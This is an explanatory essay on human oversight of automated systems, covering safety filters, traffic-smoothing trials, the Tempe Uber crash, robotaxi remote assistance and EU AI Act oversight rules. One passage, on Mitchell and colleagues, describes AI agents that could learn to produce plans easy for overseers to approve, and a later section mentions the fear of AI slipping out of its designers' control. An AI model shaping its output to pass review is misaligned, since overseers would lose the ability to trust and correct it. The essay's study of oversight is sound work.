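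The best argument for giving the person authority is that they may have information the machine lacks. Oh and colleagues' filter treats leaving the track as a failure, like hitting another car. On a public road, a driver might need to mount the verge to avoid a lorry, and a filter with the same definition of failure could resist. Oh and colleagues also trained and tested the filter in ideal weather with no tyre wear, but a driver on a real road can notice the tyres losing grip. The argument is stronger still when the task is eating dinner, because only the person knows what they want to eat.

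One argument for letting the machine override the driver is that once a driver has missed the braking point for a corner, it is too late to ask for their consent to brake. Another is that a safety guarantee holds only if the driver cannot cancel the filter's interventions. A driver who can cancel them can still steer the car into a state from which it cannot recover. These arguments favour giving the machine control in brief emergencies where everyone agrees on what counts as failure, and leaving the choice of goal to the person. The difficult cases are emergencies in which the machine is wrong about what is dangerous.

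Evidence on how people respond to overrides is limited, but it suggests that how a machine overrides them matters as well as the result. In the racing study, the last-resort filter kept people about as safe as the smooth filter did, but they felt less in control once it was on. Oh and colleagues also cite research on lane-keeping systems, which reduce lane departures but can make a vehicle bounce from one lane marking to the other. Some drivers lose confidence in these systems and switch them off. An off switch lets the driver decide whether the system runs at all, even if the machine can overrule the driver at any moment while it is running.

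For pilots, Guler and colleagues cite operational experience with airliners, including the Airbus A320 and the Boeing 737 MAX. They call it "automation surprise" when a system does something its operator did not expect, sometimes with fatal results. Better communication may help. They cite research in which people agreed more with a robot's assistance, and were more satisfied with it, when they could feel through the controls what the robot was doing.

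### Input and judgement

A driver turns the wheel slightly to the left, towards the verge. She may be looking at her phone, or she may have seen a child step out from behind a van on the right. The steering input is the same either way, so a filter that cannot detect the child makes the same correction. If she was distracted, the correction returns the car to its lane, but if she was avoiding the child, it steers the car back towards the child. Oh and colleagues measure the driver's agency by the distance between her input and the car's action. A correction of 0.1 is small by this measure, even if it defeats the purpose of the turn.

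Some designs try to infer more from the person's input. According to Trautman, most blending systems take that input literally. Trautman instead treats it as evidence of the path the person intends to follow. Jeon and colleagues let the meaning of the joystick change during a task. At first, the person moves it left or right to choose between pieces of food. Once the robot's estimate is confident enough that the person wants the tofu, the same movements adjust the angle of the fork.

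This kind of help can hold a person at the wrong goal, because the more confident the robot is, the more strongly it keeps the arm near the goal it has inferred. A person might pick up a chip and then want to dip it in salsa. Jeon and colleagues therefore train the robot so that the person can still use the joystick to move the arm towards any of the other goals. Even a correct inference about the goal may leave out the person's reason for it. The robot may correctly infer that someone wants the tofu, but not that she is avoiding the chips because of an allergy.

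If there is time, a robot that asks questions gives people more chance to explain themselves. In Ren and colleagues' system, the person can reject the listed options and supply another. Yuan and colleagues' robot rewrites an ambiguous instruction using the person's answer. But if the person answers "the plastic bowl", the robot learns only which bowl to use. If someone later left a fork in the bowl, the robot would also need to know that metal is unsafe in a microwave.

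The same gap appears when robots learn from corrections. Yuan and colleagues' robot learns from the difference between its own movements and those of a person who takes over. Liu and colleagues' robot stores the expert's actions as examples for later tasks, and in their tests it succeeded more often and asked for help less often as the collection grew. Both methods record what the expert did in a given situation, but not which features of the situation made that the right action.

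## What happens when the controller affects many people at once?

An automated car in heavy traffic affects drivers far behind it, who may never see it. Researchers who study mixed autonomy, where machines control some cars and people drive the rest, try to use this effect. They have a few automated cars adjust their speed so that everyone behind can drive more smoothly.

### How ordinary driving causes jams

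Stop-and-go waves are bands of slow traffic that move backwards along a road. They can form without an accident, a junction or even a lane change. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, give a common model of the drivers involved. Each driver tries to match the speed of the car in front and also to go as fast as the spacing allows. If s is the distance to the car in front, w is that car's speed and v is the driver's own speed, then

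acceleration = a·(w − v)/s² + b·[V(s) − v],

where V(s) is the speed the driver would like at that spacing, and a and b set how strongly the driver responds. These are reasonable habits, but when Piccoli (2023), in *Control of multi-agent systems*, simulated 22 cars on a ring road with a model of this kind, waves appeared and persisted.

This happens because drivers take time to adjust. If one driver slows by 5 km/h, the gap behind has already shrunk by the time the next driver reacts, so that driver has to slow by more. If each driver slows by 20% more than the one in front, the tenth driver back has to slow by 31 km/h, enough to stop traffic moving at 30 km/h. If each slows by 20% less, the tenth slows by only about 0.5 km/h. In the model, small disturbances grow along a long line of cars when V′(s), the extra speed a driver wants for each extra metre of spacing, is greater than b/2 + a/s².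 V′ can exceed this threshold in dense traffic, but it is close to zero on an empty road, where drivers already go as fast as they like.

A driver can absorb a traffic wave by keeping to the average speed. If the car in front alternates between ten seconds at 10 m/s and ten seconds at 4 m/s, a car that holds 7 m/s covers the same distance without braking. The gap widens by 30 m and then shrinks back, and the drivers behind have a steady car to follow.

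### The ring-road experiment

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, tested this on a single-lane ring 260 m around. They told the drivers, who were University of Arizona employees, to drive as if in rush-hour traffic, not to overtake, and to "put an emphasis on catching up to the vehicle ahead" if a gap opened. The last instruction was meant to stop the drivers from smoothing the waves themselves. The cars started evenly spaced, and a wave formed within one to three minutes. The researchers let it continue for at least 45 seconds before one car began to control its speed. A person steered that car throughout. A camera tracked every vehicle, and a device in each recorded fuel use.

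Later accounts, including Hayat and colleagues' paper, describe a ring of 22 cars. However, the largest fuel saving came from a run with 21.

| Speed control in one car | Cars | Fuel use (litres per 100 km) | Hard braking (events per vehicle per km) | Vehicles per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, with a target speed set by an observer | 21 | 24.6 → 14.1 (−42.5%) | 8.58 → 0.12 | +14.1% |
| Trained human driver, told what speed to hold | 21 | 21.8 → 17.0 (−22.1%) | 9.50 → 2.27 | +9.8% |
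| Software that estimated the average speed itself | 22 | 29.0 → 20.9 (−28.1%) | 9.66 → 2.47 | −2.5% |

Each row compares the period when the wave first appeared with the best period under control, which overstates the first controller's fuel savings. The researchers tried several target speeds in that controller's run, and 7.5 m/s gave the 42.5% saving. They then tried 8 m/s, but the traffic couldn't go that fast and the wave came back. When they returned to 7.5 m/s, fuel use was only 32% below its level during the original wave. In the 22-car run, traffic under control used 18% more fuel than it had before the wave formed.

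Each controller was tested in only one run, so the differences between them may be partly chance. But the effect was large in all three runs. In the second, a person who kept a steady speed cut fuel use by more than a fifth, so the effect doesn't depend on automation.

Large savings were also easy to find on the ring, because impatient drivers had no other lane to move into and the waves were unusually close together. In *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing*, Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2026) estimate that the ring had about seven waves per mile, roughly ten times as many as a real motorway. They list the experiment's saving as only 15% under a standard US emissions model.

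### A hundred cars in Nashville

In November 2022, a consortium called CIRCLES tested the idea on Interstate 24 near Nashville. The team put 100 cars into the morning rush hour, and these made up "upwards of 2%" of local traffic, according to the project's final report, *CIRCLES*. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024; published in *IEEE Control Systems* in 2025) describes the trial, and a companion article, *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test*, covers the planning.

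The system controlled only speed and following distance, while more than 150 hired drivers took turns steering. A central server estimated the traffic ahead, partly from commercial data about three minutes old, and sent each car a target speed. In the 97 Nissans, a small computer then adjusted the ordinary cruise control by simulating button presses. A set of 276 cameras tracked every vehicle along about four miles of the road, and the researchers estimated fuel use from each vehicle's movements and the slope of the road.

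The waves did not disappear, and Lee and colleagues had not expected them to with so few controlled cars. They give no figure for the overall fuel saving, but they describe one wave that weakened as two cars with active controllers passed through it, grew as four cars with inactive controllers passed through, and weakened again when more active ones arrived. This fits the theory, but a wave can also grow or shrink for other reasons. The controllers were on for only 38% of the time on 16 November, compared with 78% the next day, when the drivers were more comfortable with the system and communication was more reliable. The people inside the controlled cars therefore affected the result, as did the drivers behind them.

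Hayat and colleagues measured the effect of one of the 100 cars, a Toyota, as it went through a single traffic wave. Speed variance, a measure of how unevenly traffic moves, was 52% lower among the cars up to 400 m behind it than among those up to 1,400 m ahead. Oscillations reappeared about 600 m behind the car. Across all the cars up to 1,400 m behind it, the variance was 5% higher than in front. This is good evidence of a local effect, though it comes from one car and one wave.

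### Simulated and real savings

*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial's learned controllers, which the team trained by trial and error in simulation. Ji and colleagues list the savings for this work as 35% in simulation and 12–16% with field data, or between a third and a half as much.

The simulator helps explain the difference because it had a single lane and the team chose settings for its human drivers that guaranteed traffic waves would grow. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that savings shrink when simulated drivers can change lanes, or when 4% of cars are automated instead of 10%.

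Another problem is that absorbing a motorway wave can take a gap of up to 320 m, and in earlier field experiments other drivers cut into such gaps or tailgated the car leaving them. Ji and colleagues therefore calculated what a car could save if it fell no more than 160 m further behind than it otherwise would. They used more than 500,000 vehicle paths, reconstructed from average speeds on the same stretch of Interstate 24. For passenger cars, carbon dioxide emissions fell by an average of 9.8 to 14.1%, depending on the lane. With an extra gap of only 32 m, the reduction was 6 to 11%. Heavy trucks could save two to three times as much as cars.

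These estimates come from smoothing each path with full knowledge of the traffic ahead, which no real car has, but they leave out any benefit to the drivers behind. Savings of around 10% seem plausible for a car that smooths its own path, but the savings across a whole motorway are still unknown.

### What the frame includes

Traffic smoothing uses a wider frame than the merging car's planner, which considered one other driver. The reward for the learned Nashville controller includes the average fuel use of a group of vehicles, so it can rise when the vehicles behind the controlled car use less fuel. Because drivers cut into large gaps, the engineers also penalize the learned controller when its gap gets too large, and Ji and colleagues limit the gap in their calculation.

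The drivers behind the automated car are part of the system, but Stern and colleagues point out that they and the car do not cooperate, since the car counteracts people's tendency to make traffic unstable. The drivers' interests are measured mainly by fuel use, though someone stuck behind a car that leaves a long gap may care more about getting to work.

The frame also treats the amount of traffic as fixed. Ji and colleagues hold the length and duration of every trip constant, so any change in emissions must come from smoother driving. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the waves, but the calculation cannot show whether people would drive more. It also takes as given where people live and work, and that they travel by car. Vanderbilt University's *AI-powered cruise control system may pave the way to fuel efficiency* describes the influence on surrounding cars as "a kind of positive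 ripple effect", but the ripple effect trap concerns a later stage, when people change their habits in response.

### Would people drive more?

Smoother traffic could induce demand by making driving quicker, cheaper or more pleasant. Some people who now avoid the rush hour would start to drive in it. Others might give up the bus, or accept a job further from home.

The best-known evidence is about new roads. *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (Duranton and Turner, 2011) found that a 10% increase in the length of interstate lanes in a US city leads to about 10% more driving. The extra traffic came from existing residents, commercial vehicles and people moving in. If smoothing lets more cars through, as it did in two of the three ring-road runs, it might increase driving as a small amount of new road would.

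In *Projecting Travelers into a World of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Harb, Xiao and colleagues (2018) gave 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area a free chauffeur for 60 hours in one week, to imitate owning a self-driving car. The distance their cars travelled rose by 83%, and some of it was with no passenger on board. People are likely to make the most of a free service that lasts only a week, so the long-run increase would probably be smaller, and the experiment is better evidence that travel would increase than of how much.

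Neither study tested traffic smoothing. The drivers in Nashville still had to steer and watch the road, so they had much less reason than someone with a chauffeur to travel further. The trial lasted only five days, too short for commuters to change jobs or move house. If smoothing saves fuel but no time, as in the 22-car run, induced demand may be small.

Total fuel use is fuel per kilometre multiplied by kilometres driven, so if smoothing cuts fuel per kilometre by a share s, driving has to grow by s/(1 − s) to cancel the saving. For Ji and colleagues' estimates of 9.8 to 14.1%, that is 11 to 16% more driving. A 2% increase in driving would leave most of the saving intact, while an increase near 83% would far outweigh it. Extra cars would also make the traffic denser, and so more likely to form the waves the controllers are meant to remove.

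### Can the engineers model this too?

Engineers can reply that induced demand is one more feedback loop. Transport planners already forecast how travel time and cost affect the number of trips, and a designer could add the number of trips to the state of the system. The controller would then work on two timescales, adjusting speeds every second and perhaps a road toll every year. The Nashville team did anticipate one side effect of its trial. It considered sending all 100 cars round a single loop, but expected them to cause a queue at one exit that might spill back onto the motorway, so it split them between two routes.

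This is a good reply to the charge that engineers must ignore such effects. In practice, though, the data would be hard to get, because measuring how a city responds to smoother traffic would take years, and other things would change in the meantime.

Critics can accept all of this and still object that a better forecast does not settle which goal is right. Suppose everyone agrees that smoothing will cut fuel use per kilometre by 10% and increase driving by 14%, so total fuel use will rise by 2.6%. That result meets the goal of making cars more efficient but not the goal of lowering emissions. If the goal is to let people travel more, the extra driving is a benefit.

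Lee and colleagues write that their system "allows for arbitrary objective functions", although for the trial they defined the best outcome as efficient traffic flow. Somebody still has to choose the objective, and it has to be one that a fleet of cars can pursue. Ji and colleagues list three ways to cut road emissions: expanding roads, reducing travel demand and changing how people drive. They favour the third partly because it is easier to control directly. That is a good reason for a control engineer to work on it, but a city choosing between smoother motorways and better buses would need other reasons, which is why some writers want the public to deliberate over such goals.

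The critics' argument does not show that smoothing is a bad idea. People already sit and burn fuel in these waves, and a city can damp them while it debates bus service. The argument is stronger when smoothing competes with the alternatives for money or road space, or when a city cites the fuel savings as a reason to delay deciding how much driving it wants.

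## Can human judgement be relied on once the machine does most of the work?

The cars in the Nashville trial set their own speed, but each had a hired driver to steer and watch the road. Many automated systems depend on such a person to handle whatever the designers did not anticipate. More than forty years ago, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the better the automation gets, the harder it is for that person to help.

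### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers who think people are unreliable automate what they can and leave the rest to people. The remaining tasks tend to be the hardest, such as diagnosing a fault nobody has seen before. Automation also removes the routine work through which operators learn how a plant behaves.

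An experienced operator can move a plant's output to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments. An inexperienced one overcorrects, so the output swings around its target. Physical skills fade without use, so an operator who has spent years watching a screen may have become inexperienced again. That operator takes over only when something has gone wrong, which is when running the plant takes more skill than usual.

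Supervisors get even less practice as the machine improves. A supervisor who works 1,800 hours a year gets 180 chances to practise if the machine needs rescuing every 10 hours, but only one chance every five years if it needs rescuing every 9,000 hours. Bainbridge mentions a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

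Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. People who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who takes over in an emergency has to act without that knowledge.

People are bad at watching for rare faults. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. An alarm can detect faults instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. A good automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control.

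The claims about the limits on vigilance and the difference between practised and unpractised operators are based on studies. Much of the rest of the argument is Bainbridge's reasoning from those findings, though later driving experiments have tested part of it.

### Taking over from an automated car

Situation awareness is perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. People who switch from controlling a system to monitoring it tend to lose this awareness, and often their skill as well. Human factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

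*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of drivers who had to take back control. On average, drivers took about 2.7 seconds, during which a car at 108 km/h travels about 80 metres. They took longer if they were holding a phone or looking at something other than the road, and were quicker in urgent situations and when they had already practised a takeover.

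Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a simulator to resume control when there was no emergency, and they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. A system designed around the average time would give some of them far too little. Steering also remains unsteady for a while after drivers take the wheel. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

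People can also go wrong while paying full attention, because of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Wrong suggestions misled the most experienced radiologists less often, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 45%.

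### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

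The car was travelling at 45 mph (about 20 metres per second) and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, it could no longer prevent one within the design limits of its braking system. Uber had designed the system not to use emergency braking to soften an unavoidable crash, and relied on the operator to do that instead. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking while its software was driving.

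The operator was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, and a rough calculation supports this. At its initial speed, the car would cover about 112 m in 5.6 seconds. A driver who took 2.7 seconds to react would use 54 m of that, and braking at 7 m/s² would take another 29 m. A driver might have spotted the woman later than the sensors did because it was dark, but there were almost 30 m to spare. In the one second the operator actually had, the car covered about 20 m, which was too short a distance to stop in even with instant reactions.

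The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, and called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

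Uber's safety plan therefore included a very crude model of the human operator, which assumed that the operator would always be watching and react in time. The car's prediction of the pedestrian failed first, and then the assumption about the person meant to catch such failures was wrong too.

### Who takes the blame?

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when a complicated system fails, its human operator can take the moral and legal blame, even if they had little control over it, while the technology keeps its reputation. Elish compares the operator to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

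During the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water. News reports blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level they needed, and the substitute they relied on was misleading. Managers had also put up with a recurring blockage in the pipes instead of shutting down the reactor to fix it.

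Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he needed to lower it, and the plane hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. The two junior pilots had flown mostly in highly automated aircraft, so the crash may reflect the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. The controls also didn't let either pilot feel what the other was doing.

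Elish traces part of the problem to how regulators certify an autopilot. The autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. No certificate covers how the pilot and the software work together, so if the handover goes badly even though the autopilot gave the required time, the failure counts as the pilot's.

After the Tempe crash, prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. This only partly fits Elish's account. The operator could not make the car recognise a pedestrian or restore its emergency brakes, but she could have watched the road, and the NTSB found that this would probably have made a difference. Elish's account does not depend on her being blameless. The complaint is that blame was disproportionate, because the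 person closest to the crash faced a criminal penalty and those who designed her job did not.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed its software. Elish points out that the technicians had no sign that anything was wrong, and that investigators had spent months on the case and assigned fault to the manufacturer before the public heard about the accidents. An operator is more likely to become a crumple zone, blamed for the system's failure, when a dramatic accident makes the news at once and the operator seems to have had a chance to prevent it.

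### How robotaxis use remote staff

Robotaxi companies have removed the driver and now employ people in distant offices to help the cars. In early 2026, seven companies, including the driverless truck operator Aurora (2026), described these jobs in letters to Senator Markey. According to Waymo's letter, a car sends a request when it detects an ambiguous situation, an available agent replies, and the agent then returns to a general pool. The agents do not watch the cars, which avoids the vigilance problem because nobody has to stare at a screen for hours waiting for a rare fault. They also get regular practice, at least with common requests.

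A remote agent who joins a scene for a few seconds has very little situation awareness. Self-driving companies reply that safety never depends on a fast answer. Waymo's average response takes "a matter of seconds", and it says the car resolves the vast majority of its questions before an agent answers. Aurora says a truck that gets no reply will carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. Tesla gives its staff more power, letting them drive a car remotely as a last resort, at up to 10 mph, once it has slowed to 2 mph or less.

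Half of Waymo's remote agents work in the Philippines, and Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that no other company in the inquiry uses overseas staff. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the report from Senator Markey's office, criticises the practice partly because of latency, the delay in sending a signal. Waymo's typical one-way latency is 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 to those abroad. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, reported an average latency of 100 to 140 milliseconds and a worst case of 500.

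These delays would matter a great deal if someone were steering the car remotely, but they matter less for advice, because an extra tenth of a second is small compared with the seconds an agent needs to understand the scene. The public would learn more from knowing how often the cars request help and how often the advice is wrong, but all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene.

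In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent remote assistance a query about whether the bus had active signals. According to the NTSB, an agent wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. The agent was in Michigan, so overseas staffing does not explain the mistake.

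A car's ability to reject unsafe advice is a good protection when the car can check that advice, for example by detecting a cyclist on a route an agent has proposed. It is much weaker when the car asks about a fact because its own perception is uncertain, as it then has little evidence for overruling the answer.

### When many cars ask at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected up to 130,000 customers and turned off traffic lights across the city. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But the cars sometimes asked a human agent to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo says in *Autonomously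 navigating the real world* (2025) that a spike in these requests created a backlog, and that the delays added to congestion in some cases.

A small remote team can support a large fleet only if the cars need help at different times. Waymo's figures are 70 agents and 3,000 cars, and the other numbers in this example are assumed. If each request takes 30 seconds and any agent can answer it, the team can handle 140 requests a minute. When each car requests help once an hour, the fleet sends 50 requests a minute, which the team can handle easily. But if 600 cars in one city start requesting help every three minutes, they send 200 requests a minute and the rest of the fleet sends 40, so the backlog grows by 100 a minute. After ten minutes, a car that requests help has to wait about seven minutes for an answer.

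The safety of a car that stops when it is unsure depends partly on how many others stop around it. The power cut in San Francisco knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), which warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could get in the way after an earthquake or during a fire. Some of the stalled cars in San Francisco blocked one another. Clearing them might require moving particular cars first, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, and that is difficult if remote assistance treats each car separately.

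### Does adding a person improve the result?

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together on the same task. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall was fairly small, about 0.23 standard deviations.

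The average covers very different cases. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. In another, on identifying birds in photographs, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when they were not. This makes sense, because someone who is worse at a task will often be worse at judging when to overrule the machine.

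These experiments mostly tested short decisions, so they cannot show what years of monitoring do to a person. They do suggest that having a person approve every decision may make a system worse once the machine performs better than the person. A person is more useful if they have information the machine lacks.

Human review has helped in at least one large public system. Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MIDAS to accuse benefit claimants of fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds, with no human involvement. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that a later audit found 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. Reviewers probably prevented many false accusations, although the cases they saw may have differed from the others. But nearly half of the accusations they approved were wrong, so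 it is hard to call them a reliable safeguard.

Over time, supervising a machine may make people worse at supervising. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues this about AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little direct human involvement. Someone overseeing an agent has to follow a lot of rapidly changing information and approve actions repeatedly, and may stop reading the requests closely. They also get less practice at the underlying work. If developers then train the agent on those approvals, it may learn to produce plans that are easy to approve, which would weaken oversight further.

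Mitchell and colleagues took no new measurements for this position paper. The studies they cite found less critical thinking and too much trust among people who use AI, and one early study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with its help. Writing an essay with AI differs from overseeing an agent, so their claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" is an inference from related evidence. The inference is plausible because Bainbridge's operators lost skills in much the same way. They describe the training loop as a possibility and do not show that it has happened.

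They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise while the work is under way. They also argue that agents are changing too quickly for people to settle into good habits. Experiments that follow the same overseers for months could test both claims.

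### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help overseers remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

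Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties were to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and in August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. Cars and aircraft mostly fall outside Article 14 because they have their own approval rules, though the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules for them.

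Mitchell and colleagues object that rules of this kind list what an overseer must be able to do but barely address whether anyone realistically can. For example, warning the overseer of a fast system about automation bias does not give them time to think.

Crootof and colleagues see a wider mistake, which they call the MABA-MABA trap. The name comes from engineers' old lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at", which were used to divide up work. Policymakers assume that adding a person to an algorithm will combine the machine's speed and consistency with the person's flexibility and understanding of context, but it can just as easily combine their weaknesses. The person can slow the machine down and add their own biases, while the machine can work too quickly for the person to use their judgement. A judge who sees a risk score before setting bail could fail in either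 way.

Part of their remedy is to make lawmakers state what the human in the loop is for. They list nine roles, including correcting errors, taking over when the machine breaks down, explaining decisions, protecting the dignity of those affected, slowing the process down and accepting liability. These roles require different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who explains a decision must understand it but may not need to change it. Someone who accepts liability only has to be present, so a rule meant to protect the public can create a moral crumple zone.

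### Keeping people able to intervene

Bainbridge's argument does not show that automation makes systems less safe overall, because a system can outperform the people it replaces even if its human backup is imperfect. Elish accepts that automation has made flying significantly safer. Waymo's letter reports that, over 127 million miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas. That figure covers the cars and their remote staff together, so it doesn't show how much the staff contributed.

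Remote staff can also do things that a car cannot easily do. When a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, California, an agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The child had minor injuries. One case cannot show how much remote staff help, but this task suited a person because the agent did not have to prevent a crash within a second.

Bainbridge recommends a reliable automatic response for faults that develop in seconds. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the system. A safety filter is one such response. Uber took a step towards this after the Tempe crash by making the Volvo's emergency braking available while Uber's software was driving, and the NTSB found that this reduced the risk.

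For slower problems, people can practise. Bainbridge suggests that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or use a simulator if that is impossible. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has imagined, so training has to teach general ways of solving problems as well as set responses. All this costs money, and the most reliable systems may need the most training because their operators get the least experience on the job. Waymo retrains its agents every six months and uses recordings of real events in its simulations.

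Mitchell and colleagues propose similar exercises for people who oversee AI agents, along with enforced breaks and rotation between tasks. They also suggest that overseers record their own judgement before seeing the machine's, which should make a wrong suggestion less likely to sway them. An organisation could check whether overseers are still paying attention by planting known errors and counting how many they catch. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a machine's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting the machine. An organisation might preserve that trust by telling overseers about the tests and identifying each planted error afterwards, though constant testing could feel like surveillance.

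US railway regulators have gone further than most in writing such ideas into law. Crootof and colleagues describe rules for systems that stop a train automatically to prevent an accident. Designers must keep the operator actively involved, give adequate warning before the operator has to act, and explain what the automation is doing and why. Railway companies must also write down their assumptions about human performance so they can later compare them with what happens in service. Uber could have used recordings from the camera pointed at its test car's operator in this way if it had written down its assumption that operators would watch the road.

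## How does the field relate to AI safety and fair machine learning?

Uber's safety plan assumed its operator would always be watching. Researchers in AI safety and fair machine learning also build assumptions about people into their methods, but their assumptions differ, partly because they aim to prevent different harms. Andrus and colleagues associate human-in-the-loop (HIL) autonomy with the risk of accidents, AI safety with extinction and fair machine learning with inequality.

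Many AI safety researchers fear that an AI system could become too capable for its designers to control while it pursues a goal that nobody intended. In the standard example, a machine designed only to make paperclips efficiently ends up destroying humanity. They try to act long before such a danger arrives. Fair machine learning researchers responded to systems already in use, such as the COMPAS risk scores. HIL autonomy covers both timescales, since its researchers study the next second of a car's movement and how large fleets might change the way people travel.

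### Four axes of comparison

Dean and colleagues warn against taking the fields' names too literally, because researchers in all three want systems that are safe, fair and able to run without constant supervision. They compare the fields on four axes.

| Axis | HIL autonomy | AI safety | Fair machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Precise control | Epistemic alignment | Distributive guarantees |
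| Optimisation | Reachability | Mechanism design | Classification |
| Consensus | Certification | Forecasting | Debate |
| Failure | Stability | Provable benefit | Contestability |

The *value* axis concerns what researchers count as good work. In HIL autonomy, this is precise control of a machine with people around it. In AI safety, it is epistemic alignment, which means that a system could learn any preference a person might have. The designer then doesn't have to decide which values matter, because the machine infers them from what people do. In fair machine learning, it is distributive guarantees, which are promises about who gets loans, jobs or bail. Researchers take a standard that institutions already claim to follow, such as equal treatment, and write it in a form that a program can satisfy.

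*Optimisation* concerns how the mathematical problem relates to the outside world. HIL researchers start from the dynamics, which they treat as fixed by physics, law or custom, and use reachability analysis to find ways to avoid the worst states. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, starts from the outcome the designer wants and works back to incentives that would produce it. An AI safety researcher might therefore make roads safe by giving every road user a reason to behave as the model requires. Classification sorts cases at a single moment, such as which loans to grant or refuse, and leaves the surrounding institution unchanged.

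The *consensus* axis describes how researchers agree on which risks matter, and whom they consult. AI safety researchers have relied on forecasts, often by senior computer scientists, of when AI will reach a given level of ability. In fair machine learning, computer scientists debate with lawyers and social scientists, and many of them want people harmed by the technology to take part. HIL autonomy inherited certification from aerospace, where companies such as Boeing develop specifications with a regulator. Once a specification exists, there is usually little further argument about it.

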